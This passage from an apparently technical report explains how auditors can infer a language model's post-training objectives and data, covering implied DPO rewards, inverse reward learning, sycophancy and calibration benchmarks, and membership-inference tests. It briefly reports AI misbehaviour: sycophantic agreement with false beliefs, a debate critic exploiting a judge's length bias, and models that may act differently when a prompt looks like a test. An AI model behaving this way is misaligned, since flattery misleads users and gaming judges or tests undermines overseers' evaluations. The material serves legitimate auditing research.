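Here r is the response's reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to that prompt add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives responses A and B a 50% chance each, A's reward is 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1. A's odds grow by a factor of exp(0.2 / 0.1) = 7.4, which raises its probability to 88%.

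Taking logarithms turns the formula around:

r = β × log(P_new / P_start) + β × log Z

An auditor with both models can calculate the first term. Z is out of reach, because it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt and cancels when the auditor compares two of them:

r(A) − r(B) = β × [Δ(A) − Δ(B)]

If training raised response A's log-probability by 12 and response B's by 4, and β is 0.1, the implied reward gap is 0.1 × (12 − 4) = 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.8 means that the judge would prefer A about 69% of the time. This mild preference corresponds to a roughly 3,000-fold increase in A's odds relative to B.

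The method can only compare responses to the same prompt, so adding five points to the reward for every answer to a cooking question would produce the same model. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

### Reading criteria from the implied reward

To use the formula, an auditor can collect several responses to each prompt, rank them by implied reward and look for what the top ones share. Pairs that differ in a single property give clearer results. For example, the auditor might write each answer with and without an apology, then average the difference in implied reward over a few hundred prompts. If confident wrong answers keep outranking hesitant correct ones, that casts doubt on a developer's claim that it rewarded accuracy.

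Because the auditor supplies the text, this can reveal criteria that never appear in the model's own writing. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of routes through a network of points. Only the preferred route in each pair visited every point once and returned to the start. The model's implied reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, although the model could not produce any correct routes itself.

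The same paper found that implied rewards depend more on a response's exact wording than do the scores of a separate reward model trained on the same data. Implied rewards usually ranked paraphrased or translated responses less accurately than the reward model did, but they did as well or better on mathematics and code. An auditor should therefore phrase each test response in several ways and check that the ranking holds.

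The log ratio also exaggerates changes in rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its log-probability rises by 6.9, which looks like a large reward for a token neither model is likely to write. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by multiplying the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. The rare token's score falls almost to zero, while a token that rises from 10% to 30% scores 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22.

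To test the correction, the researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma model to favor ten words related to authority. The weighted score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried, but the fine-tuning was supervised, so there was no reward to recover. They also calculated the implied reward for turning a Gemma model into a Llama model, although neither was trained from the other. Among one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, this reward was highest for "Freedom" and second lowest for "Love". An implied reward can be calculated for any two models, so finding one is not evidence of preference training.

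### Where the formula breaks down

The auditor usually doesn't know β, and without it can infer the ranking of responses but not the strength of the preferences. Published values vary widely. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) used a β of 0.1 for DPO, and *WildTrace* used 5 when training an Olmo 3 model. In the example above, a β of 5 would turn the 69% preference into near certainty. Some training methods also divide a response's log-probability by its length, which can change the ranking, so the auditor needs to know the exact loss.

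The formula also describes the best possible model, but real training stops before reaching it. Early stopping makes the rewards look smaller than they were, and probably distorts them most for responses the model rarely produced during reinforcement learning. Some runs have no penalty. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) sets it to zero for GRPO, on the grounds that the raw base model is a poor reference for a run that starts from a later checkpoint. Without the penalty, the best possible model would always give the highest-scoring response, and how much the probabilities change depends largely on the length of the run.

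When a model is trained in several stages, the total change in log-probability is the sum of the changes at each stage. Suppose the increases of 12 for A and 4 for B were measured from the base model to the final release. If SFT contributed 11 of A's increase and 1 of B's, preference training contributed only 1 and 3, so its reward favored B even though A's total increase was larger. The auditor therefore needs the checkpoint from which preference training began. Developers commonly use a frozen copy of that checkpoint as the reference for DPO.

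The auditor may have no usable reference model, either because the developer withheld the earlier checkpoint or because the training method doesn't use one. SimPO and ORPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as alternatives to DPO, are two such methods. The auditor could rank responses by the final model's probabilities alone, but these mix the effects of training with how common the words are. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found such probabilities much messier than a reward model's scores, with words like "The" and "A" near the top of many lists.

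### Learning a reward from outputs

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behavior. Researchers developed it mainly for robotics and other control problems. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applied it to two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters.

In one study, researchers trained a smaller and a larger language model by reinforcement learning to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward without using the classifier. They paired toxic text from before the training with non-toxic text from after it, and fitted a scoring function that gave the later text the higher score. The function was a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal representation of the text. On 500 new sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards classified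 84.2% correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one.

High accuracy did not identify a unique reward function. The researchers saved a version of the function after each of 60 passes through the data. For the smaller model, they show eight versions that separate toxic from non-toxic text about equally well but score it differently. Some mainly punish toxic sentences, and others mainly reward harmless ones. In theory, infinitely many reward functions would fit. The researchers see this as an advantage because a developer can choose the version that suits its purpose. But an auditor can't tell from the outputs which reward function the developer used.

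*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) deals with the ambiguity by estimating a range of plausible rewards. The range starts wide and narrows over five rounds of new pairs. If it stays wide for some kind of prompt, the auditor knows not to rely on the result there. On a helpfulness task, the recovered reward picked the trained model's response in 72.5% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 72.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one, where guessing would give 50%.

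They also tested the recovered toxicity reward by training a new model on it. When trained on the first round's reward, the new model learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive, broken text. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier did. Training is a harder test than ranking because a reward can rank existing responses correctly and still describe what the developer wanted badly.

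In both studies, the researchers already knew which property to look for. For a closed model, Joselowitz and colleagues advise choosing prompts that bring out the property of interest, so the auditor must suspect an objective before testing for it. The fitted reward could also be tracking a related property. If all the non-toxic examples are polite, a reward for politeness fits as well as a reward for non-toxicity, and the auditor would need rude but harmless text, or polite but toxic text, to tell the two apart.

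### Inferring written principles

A list of numerical weights is hard to compare with a developer's stated policy. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to express preferences as a short list of written principles:

1. Show a language model pairs of responses with the preferred one marked, and ask it to propose principles that explain each choice.
2. Group similar principles and keep one from each group.
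3. Ask the model which response each principle favors, and keep the principles that agree with the original choices most often.
4. Give the final list to an AI judge and see how many choices it gets right on new pairs.

The method needs preference data, which an outside auditor may not have. The auditor could try to create some by marking whichever response in each pair has the higher implied reward, though any errors in the implied reward would carry over into the principles.

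Findeis and colleagues tested the method on human preferences between chatbot answers. With the original labels, an AI judge given the recovered principles did no better than one told only to pick the better answer. When they reversed every label, the judge with the principles agreed with 66% of the reversed labels, compared with 27% for the judge without them. The method therefore works best on unusual preferences. If an auditor recovers "prefer the more helpful answer", the principle may reflect little more than what the judge would have chosen anyway.

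A follow-up by Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, gives more reasons for caution. Across 18 combinations of datasets and models, judges using the principles matched 64.5% of held-out choices on average, and a refined method raised this to 65.5%. Quite different lists of principles worked equally well. Even a fixed list was ambiguous, since having an AI judge read the whole list gave the same choice as taking one vote per principle on only 73% of pairs.

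A recovered list of principles summarizes choices but is weak evidence of how they were made. The method produces written principles even from the choices of crowdworkers who were never shown any, so an auditor who recovers a sensible list from a model has not confirmed that its developer used AI feedback under written principles.

### Less varied answers

Auditors can also look for habits that preference optimization tends to produce. Most tests for these habits need only the model's outputs, though a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Tone and formatting are less useful because they may just reflect the model's family.

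Preference-optimized models often give similar answers every time because, under the formula above, a slight preference for one answer can remove most of the variety. Suppose ten answers are equally likely and one has a reward 0.3 higher than the rest. With a β of 0.1, its odds grow 20-fold, and its probability rises from 10% to 69%.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the effect in Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and calculated how far apart the answers were in meaning. The figures are averages over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

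| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | 93% |

A loss of diversity doesn't identify the algorithm that caused it. DPO removed 23 points of diversity from one version of the model but only 4 from the Think version, which had already lost most of its diversity during SFT on data from just two teacher models. An auditor who compared only the base and final checkpoints would see almost the same loss in both versions and could not tell which stage had caused it.

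Training can also reduce variety just by eliminating wrong answers. When the researchers looked only at correct answers, 38% of the loss of variety remained on one programming benchmark and 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions. An auditor should therefore compare only correct answers where possible, and compare them by meaning, because the post-trained models often gave much the same answer in wording as varied as before.

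Reinforcement learning on checkable answers may have a larger effect than the RL-Zero row suggests. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found fewer distinct final answers to training questions after reinforcement learning than in samples from the base model, even for questions the model had not solved. Counting final answers and measuring the distance between whole responses can give different results.

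### Longer answers

Human judges may mistake a long answer for a thorough one, and a reward fitted to their choices then favors length itself. AI judges can have the same bias, and the critic in Kenton and colleagues' early debate runs exploited it.

The loss can add to the problem. Long responses have low total probabilities. If each token has a log-probability of −1, a 300-token response totals −300 and a 100-token response totals −100. A method that compares totals directly must raise the longer response's average above −0.33 per token before that response scores higher than the shorter one. SimPO avoids this by dividing each total by the number of tokens, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that without this step the model comes to prefer long responses. DPO also uses totals, but it measures them relative to the starting model, which removes the initial disadvantage.

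The simplest test is to compare the average number of tokens in answers to the same prompts before and after the preference stage. But SFT on long examples also makes answers longer. The Olmo 3 Think models, for instance, learned from about 2.3 million examples of written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning can also lengthen answers if longer reasoning makes them correct more often.

A better test is to take a concise answer, add sentences that contribute nothing, and compare the implied rewards of the two versions. If the padded answer gains more during the preference stage on most prompts, the training favored length itself. With only the base and final models, the auditor again could not separate this effect from that of SFT.

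### Agreement with the user

Language models often tell users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when preference optimization makes it worse. With light training, a model agrees with a user's false belief more often if responses that agree receive a higher average reward than responses that correct the user. With heavier training, a few agreeable responses with very high rewards can have the same effect, even if corrections receive a higher average reward.

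The same reward can also leave a clear sign on questions where the starting model was unsure and almost none where it was confident. Suppose agreeing always earns 0.1 more reward than correcting, and β is 0.1, so that training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.7. A model that agreed 30% of the time would then agree 54% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time would rise only to 2.7%.

This mechanism doesn't show that preference training is the usual cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on checkpoints of SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

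| Benchmark | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when challenged | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sharing the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flattering or indirect personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. On the opinion and advice benchmarks, SFT raised every model's score. A rise between the base and final models on these benchmarks is therefore about as likely with preference training as with SFT alone. For Olmo 3, the last stage, RLVR, raised agreement with opinions by 11.7 points, while DPO raised it by 2.2.

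A different measurement separates the stages somewhat better. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions. They argue that the usual measure, how often a model changes its answer, combines how firmly the model held its answer with how strongly the user's claim pulled it away. Suppose a claim shifts the log-odds toward a wrong answer by 1.5. A base model that favored the right answer by 1 will switch, and a post-trained model that favored it by 3 won't, even though the claim shifted both by the same amount.

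The study separated deference to claims from giving in to a bare objection. Every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more to a professor's than to an unreliable source's. But base models mostly kept their answers when told only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base did, however firmly it had held them. Even checkpoints trained with SFT alone did this, so giving in to a bare objection is a sign of post-training but not of preference optimization in particular.

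The first row of the table seems to contradict this, since the base models there gave in most often, but differences between the tests could explain it. Yang and colleagues challenged the models with arguments and citations as well as simple objections. They also used free-form conversation, which base models handle badly, and had another model grade it. An auditor should use the same questions, format and objection for both checkpoints, and measure how firmly each held its original answer.

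### Worse calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. If half the answers have 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, the error is (0.20 + 0) / 2 = 0.10.

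Training for reward can widen these gaps because it concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answer, even when the evidence doesn't support that much confidence. The reward may also encourage guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

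Calibration can worsen substantially after post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on 22,267 factual questions. Calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo 12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B. These comparisons cover all of post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of the preference stage.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared calibration after SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO. SFT produced a calibration error of 0.034, partly because it trained on the model's own correct answers. Reinforcement learning left an error of 0.135, which was slightly lower than before that training because accuracy had improved. DPO followed a similar pattern. The methods differed more clearly in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen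 wrong one 88% of the time after SFT, 81% after reinforcement learning and 79% after DPO.

Training without a preference judge can also make a model overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that RLVR made models more overconfident on mathematics, and *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect from GRPO and related algorithms. The chat format also contributes, because a post-trained model is more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer from a user.

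A bad reward does not always detectably worsen calibration, either. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a GRPO run that rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The model's calibration seemed to get worse, but the change was not statistically significant. A normal calibration score would therefore not have ruled out sycophancy training in this model.

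### Preferred responses that become less likely

DPO can make even the preferred responses less probable. Its loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected). Raising the preferred response's log-probability by 10 and leaving the rejected one's unchanged gives a difference of 10. Lowering them by 5 and 15 respectively gives the same difference, and therefore the same loss, but makes both responses less likely than before training.

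Each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, but both pushes change the same weights. If the model represents the two responses similarly, pushing down the rejected one can also lower the preferred one. The lost probability may go to responses that nobody ranked. Karouzos and colleagues cite this effect, known as likelihood displacement, as one way preference training changes what a model writes.

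An auditor who has some of the preference pairs can measure Δ for both responses in each pair, using the checkpoint from just before the preference stage. If both responses have become less probable and the rejected one has fallen further, the result fits DPO. SFT on the preferred responses would not easily explain this result, because it directly raises their probability.

Other training can produce the same pattern. A later round of SFT in a different style would make both responses less likely, and could easily affect one more than the other. Reinforcement learning could do the same, since it moves probability toward text the model generates itself. Without the actual pairs, the auditor can only test similar ones, where the effect may be weaker or missing.

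### Telling one algorithm from another

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compared how well several algorithms trained models to answer from a supplied passage. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, GRPO produced small gains, SFT on conflicting information produced moderate ones, and DPO produced the largest. But the trained models still relied largely on the same attention heads as the starting model, with seven or eight of the original top eight remaining. The algorithms changed how strongly the models used an existing mechanism. An auditor would need comparable training runs to know how large a change to expect from each algorithm.

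The behavioral signs have the same limitation, because each can appear without preference training. SFT on narrow data can reduce diversity more than DPO does, agreement with users often appears before any preference training, and RLVR can cause overconfidence without a preference judge. Any of these signs is evidence of some post-training, but an auditor could usually tell that from a short conversation. They are evidence of preference training only when the auditor has the checkpoints immediately before and after that stage, and even then they don't identify the algorithm.

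Falling likelihoods are a more specific sign, because they follow from a loss that compares two fixed responses. An auditor who has the preference pairs could make the test more informative by also measuring the likelihoods of paraphrases of each response. DPO trains the model on the exact wording, so the likelihood gap between preferred and rejected responses should widen more for the originals than for the paraphrases. RLHF uses the pairs to train only the reward model, and the language model may never receive them as input, so the gap should change by similar amounts for originals and paraphrases. This difference would be harder to detect if the developer had also used the preferred responses for SFT.

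These habits don't identify the judge, because human rankings, AI feedback and debate verdicts can all favor long, confident or agreeable answers. An auditor can learn more about the judge from the implied reward, by choosing pairs of answers on which two possible judges would disagree and checking which judge's preferences the model's probabilities match.

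## Testing whether particular data was used

Sometimes an auditor wants to know whether the developer trained the model on a text the auditor already has, such as a benchmark question, a ranked pair of responses or a set of written principles. Tests for this are called membership inference. They try to distinguish members, the texts in the training data, from non-members.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) developed an early test of this kind for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained a second model to distinguish a classifier's predictions on its training examples from its predictions on new ones. Researchers usually call these tests attacks because learning that a person's record is in the data can reveal something private, as with the hospital discharge records in one of the paper's datasets.

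Membership inference is a hypothesis test, like the independence tests for weights. The null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model without a given text. The auditor calculates a score from the model's probabilities and rejects the null hypothesis if such a high score would be rare among models trained without the text.

### Scoring a single text

The simplest score is the loss, the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens. Training lowers the loss on training examples, so the auditor flags any text whose loss falls below a threshold. But predictable text has a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on it. A variant called Min-K% Prob averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, so common phrases count for less.

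A better test compares the model with a reference model that has not seen the text. Suppose the loss on a legal clause is 2.0 for the model and 2.6 for the reference, while the loss on a polite greeting is 1.0 for both. The comparison flags the clause because the model's loss is 0.6 lower than the reference's, whereas a threshold of 1.5 on the model's loss alone would flag only the greeting. For post-training data, the natural reference is the checkpoint saved just before the stage being tested.

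The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, measures how much difference the text itself makes. The auditor trains many models similar to the target, called shadow models, half of them with the text and half without. The auditor then fits a normal curve to the losses of each half and computes

score = P(target's loss | trained with the text) / P(target's loss | trained without it)

Suppose the shadow models trained with the text have an average loss of 2.0 and the others 2.1, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A target with a loss of 1.95 is 0.5 standard deviations below the first average and 1.5 below the second. The score is exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(−1.5²/2) = 2.7, which would raise an initial estimate of 50% that the target was trained on the text to 73%. LiRA is one of the strongest attacks known, but few auditors could afford to train a hundred copies of a large model.

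### Accuracy and false positives

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a test can support an accusation. Compare two imaginary tests, each run on equal numbers of members and non-members:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 5% | 60% |
| Non-members flagged | 0.01% | 40% |
| Average accuracy | 52.5% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 500 | 1.5 |
| Chance of membership after a flag, starting from 1% | 83% | 1.5% |

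Auditors should measure the share of members a test detects at a very low false positive rate. A test can be right more often than another and still provide almost no evidence when it flags an example, while the less accurate test misses almost every member but provides strong evidence when it does flag one.

Many papers instead report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a test with an AUC of 0.7 detects only about 6% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

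### Results on language models

Several tests at first seemed to work on language models. To evaluate them, researchers needed texts they knew were not in the training data, and they often used articles written after the developer had collected that data. On a benchmark built this way from Wikipedia, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of nearly 0.7.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, found that the test was detecting the age of articles, through their topics and style, rather than whether a model had trained on them. When they repeated the test on Pythia models, using Wikipedia articles that the developers had held back from the same collection as the training data, the AUC fell to about 0.5. They then compared the held-back articles with newer ones. The models had trained on neither group, but the test still labeled the older articles as members, with an AUC of 0.7.

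An auditor could easily repeat this mistake with post-training data. If contractors wrote the suspected examples and the auditor's staff wrote the comparison set, the auditor could mistake a difference in writing style for evidence that the model was trained on the suspected examples.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how well a strong attack works without this flaw. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a set of web texts, and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models. For models trained for one pass over a typical amount of data, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Tests that use less compute are unlikely to do better. Even among the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be members for one model, 287 were not.

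Training texts were easier to detect when they were repeated. Two passes through half the data, instead of one pass through all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. Texts used late in training were also easier to detect. Post-training data comes last, and developers often go through it more than once, so it should be easier to detect than pretraining data.

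A positive result may not identify the exact text used in training. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that attacks frequently flag examples that were not in the training data but closely resemble ones that were. A developer accused of training on one benchmark question could reply that it had trained on a similar one. This ambiguity matters less to an auditor who only wants to know what kind of data the developer used.

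### When nobody knows the false positive rate

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that these attacks cannot settle a dispute over a large commercial model because nobody can directly measure their false positive rate, which is how often the test would flag a model trained without the text. Measuring it would mean retraining the model many times without the text, which is far too expensive, and outsiders don't know the rest of the training data.

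Researchers usually run the test on other texts instead and count how many known non-members it flags. Zhang and colleagues object that a model may happen to give the disputed text a low loss for reasons that don't apply to the others. Finding comparable texts is also difficult. An auditor can compare texts from just before and just after the date when the developer stopped collecting data, but the results don't apply to older texts. The developer may also have collected the source of these texts much earlier, in which case none of them are members.

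Unpublished drafts can be poor non-members because the published version influences other texts, and the model may have learned from those. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on no text from the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles use the name.

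They accept three kinds of evidence. One is a planted example, or canary, which the data's owner picks at random before the developer collects the data. For instance, a publisher could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of a web page. If the model later finds this number more probable than nearly all the alternatives, it very likely trained on the page. For a model that did not, the planted number is equally likely to take any rank, so

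false positive rate ≤ k / N

when the auditor flags a number that ranks in the top k of N candidates. Ranking in the top 10 of 1,000 by luck has a probability of at most 1%, however the developer trained the model. The training-order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues is valid for a similar reason, since it relies on a random shuffle.

An auditor has to plant the text before training, and the planted text must not influence anything else people write. A developer might also filter out strings that look random. With the developer's cooperation, an auditor could also plant examples in post-training data, including data that passes through an oversight method.

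The second kind of evidence is a watermark, a slight preference in the text for a secret, randomly chosen set of tokens. A model trained on watermarked text picks up some of that preference, and researchers have detected it when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. A developer that watermarks its model's outputs could use this method to look for other models distilled from them.

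The third is verbatim extraction, in which a short prompt leads the model to write out a long, unpredictable passage. The false positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. A passage of several sentences has so many plausible outputs that chance is not a credible explanation.

### Combining many examples

An auditor who suspects that a developer used a whole dataset has a much easier task. Suppose members score 0.1 standard deviations higher than non-members on average. For a single example, even the best threshold would be right only about 52% of the time. But averages over many examples vary much less. With 2,000 members and 2,000 comparable non-members, the standard error of the difference is

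√(1/2,000 + 1/2,000) = 0.0316

and the z-score is 0.1 / 0.0316, or about 3.2. A z-score that high would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. With 200 examples in each group, it would be only 1.0.

If the developer used only half of the suspected examples, the average gap would shrink to 0.05 and the z-score to 1.6. This helps explain why methods that test whole datasets can miss partial use. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents a method that doesn't need token probabilities, but acknowledges that the method can fail when the developer trained on fewer than half of the samples.

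Averaging over many examples magnifies bias as well as evidence. If a difference in style between the two groups is enough to shift the scores by 0.1 standard deviations, the z-score is again 3.2, and adding more examples makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Maini and colleagues built a test called dataset inference on this principle:

1. The data's owner supplies the suspected examples and comparable examples that the developer could not have seen.
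2. The auditor calculates 52 different membership scores for every example.
3. Using half the examples, the auditor fits the weighted sum of scores that best separates the two groups.
4. The auditor applies this sum to the other half and tests whether the group averages differ.

Fitting and testing on separate examples keeps the auditor from mistaking a chance pattern for evidence. Weighting the scores is necessary because no single score worked on every kind of text. For instance, a score based on swapping in synonyms did well on philosophy papers but worse than guessing on medical abstracts.

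The researchers tested a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on 20 parts of its training data, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. With 1,000 examples, the test gave a p-value below 0.1 for all 20 parts, and often far below. About 100 examples were enough for more than half of them. When neither group of examples came from the training data, the test never gave a p-value below 0.1. These 20 results without a false positive are encouraging, but they are too few to establish that the false positive rate is low.

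Comparable examples are hard to obtain. Maini and colleagues suggest that authors use their unpublished drafts, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a final version is usually more polished than a draft, and that published text can influence other text. Owners of post-training data can avoid much of this difficulty. For example, a company that sells preference data could set aside a random tenth of it before delivering the rest, which would make the two groups comparable.

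### Preference pairs

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested whether an auditor can detect the ranked pairs used in preference optimization. They compared DPO with RLHF using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Their score for a pair uses the checkpoint from before preference training as the reference:

score = P_new(preferred) / P_start(preferred) − P_new(rejected) / P_start(rejected)

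The AUCs for recognizing pairs from the training data were:

| Model | Data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Stack Exchange answers | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 | Stack Exchange answers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 | Film reviews | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | Film reviews | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | Film reviews | 0.56 | 0.51 |

DPO leaves a stronger trace because it trains the language model on the pairs themselves. If the normal-curve assumption holds, an AUC of 0.93 means detecting about 40% of members at a 1% false positive rate, which is useful even for single pairs.

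The near-chance results for PPO also suggest that the test was not simply detecting a difference in style between the training pairs and the others. Such a difference would probably have given the test some success with PPO as well.

DPO training on the film reviews left much less trace. The preferred response was the more positive one, and Mistral 7B could tell preferred from rejected responses with over 90% accuracy after seeing a fifth of the data. Because it had learned a general rule, the model treated new pairs much like the ones it had trained on. Membership tests are therefore likely to work best where the judge's choices are hard to predict.

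The test doesn't require the exact starting checkpoint. When Feng and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model with the 3-billion-parameter version as the reference, the AUC on Stack Exchange pairs fell only from 0.91 to 0.88.

Unlike a loss threshold, the pair score depends on which response the judge preferred, so swapping the labels reverses its sign. A high score is evidence that the model was trained on the verdict as well as the text. The score could help an auditor check a claim that a developer ran DPO on debate verdicts, if the auditor had those verdicts and comparable ones the developer left out. If the developer instead used the verdicts to train a reward model, the same test on the language model would probably find nothing.

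### Reinforcement learning data

Reinforcement learning leaves a weaker memory of any fixed text than SFT does. In three passes of SFT on a 300-token response, each pass raises the probability of the same 300 tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses on every pass, usually in different words, and training strengthens whatever the successful ones have in common. A pass-or-fail reward also carries little information about any particular token, whereas SFT supplies a target for every one. The prompt stays the same across passes, but developers usually don't train the model to predict it.

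Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, looked for a different trace. They reasoned that rewarding a model on a question narrows it to one line of reasoning, which it then finds hard to leave. Their test, Self-Critique, has four steps:

1. Ask the question, always choosing the most probable next token.
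2. Show the model its answer and ask for a different solution.
3. For every token in both answers, calculate the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about that token.
4. Compare the two sequences of entropies. The more similar they are, the likelier it is that the model trained on the question.

To test Self-Critique, researchers added questions from mathematics and logic benchmarks to the reinforcement learning data and kept similar ones out. The method had an average AUC of 0.70 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.64 for a DeepSeek mathematics model of the same size. Three tests based on the probabilities of the model's responses averaged 0.42–0.53, which is close to guessing.

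Some of these results rest on very few questions. For each of the two competition-mathematics benchmarks, the researchers compared 15 members with 15 non-members. With a sample that small, an AUC of 0.72 has a margin of error of roughly 0.18.

Self-Critique is too weak to identify single questions reliably, but it could be useful when scores are averaged over many questions. Under the normal-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.64 means that members score about 0.5 standard deviations higher than non-members. Comparing 100 members with 100 similar non-members would then give a z-score of about 3.6. A company that suspected a developer of training on its private benchmark could run this test if it had held back a random subset of the questions.

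Pretraining on the same data can hide the signal. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems that were probably in many models' pretraining data, the AUC was only 0.59. It rose to 0.88 on the tenth of the problems that the researchers rated least likely to have appeared in pretraining.

Tao and colleagues also tested their method, Self-Critique, on preference data and measured an AUC of 0.62 for both PPO and DPO. Feng and colleagues reported a much higher AUC of 0.93 for DPO, but they used different data and an earlier checkpoint, which Self-Critique does not use. An earlier checkpoint is worth using when an auditor has one.

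An auditor who has the weights can also examine the model's internal representations. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) compare these representations layer by layer and report better detection than methods that use only outputs. They found, for example, that the representations of questions from the reinforcement learning data were more sensitive to small disturbances.

### Getting a model to write out its training data

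All of these tests require the auditor to have the suspected data. With an open model, the auditor may be able to extract some of it from the model itself. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used the special markers that chat software puts around each message. These markers typically first appear in post-training. When given only the marker that opens a user's message, a model wrote a question, and often an answer, that resembled its post-training data.

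Researchers generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and searched the model's 939,000 published SFT examples for the closest match to each. They found almost no copying when they compared characters, but at least ten times as much when they compared meaning, using numerical representations of the texts. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with its answer and working, but changed most of the wrong options. The character-based similarity was 0.70, below the usual cutoff of 0.9, while the similarity in meaning was 0.99.

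A close match in meaning is weaker evidence than a verbatim match. In a smaller comparison, samples that began without the chat marker had an average best similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.89 for those that began with it. Almost any mathematics question will closely resemble at least one of 939,000 examples. To use such matches as evidence, an auditor would need to know how closely samples from a model trained on other data would match the same examples.

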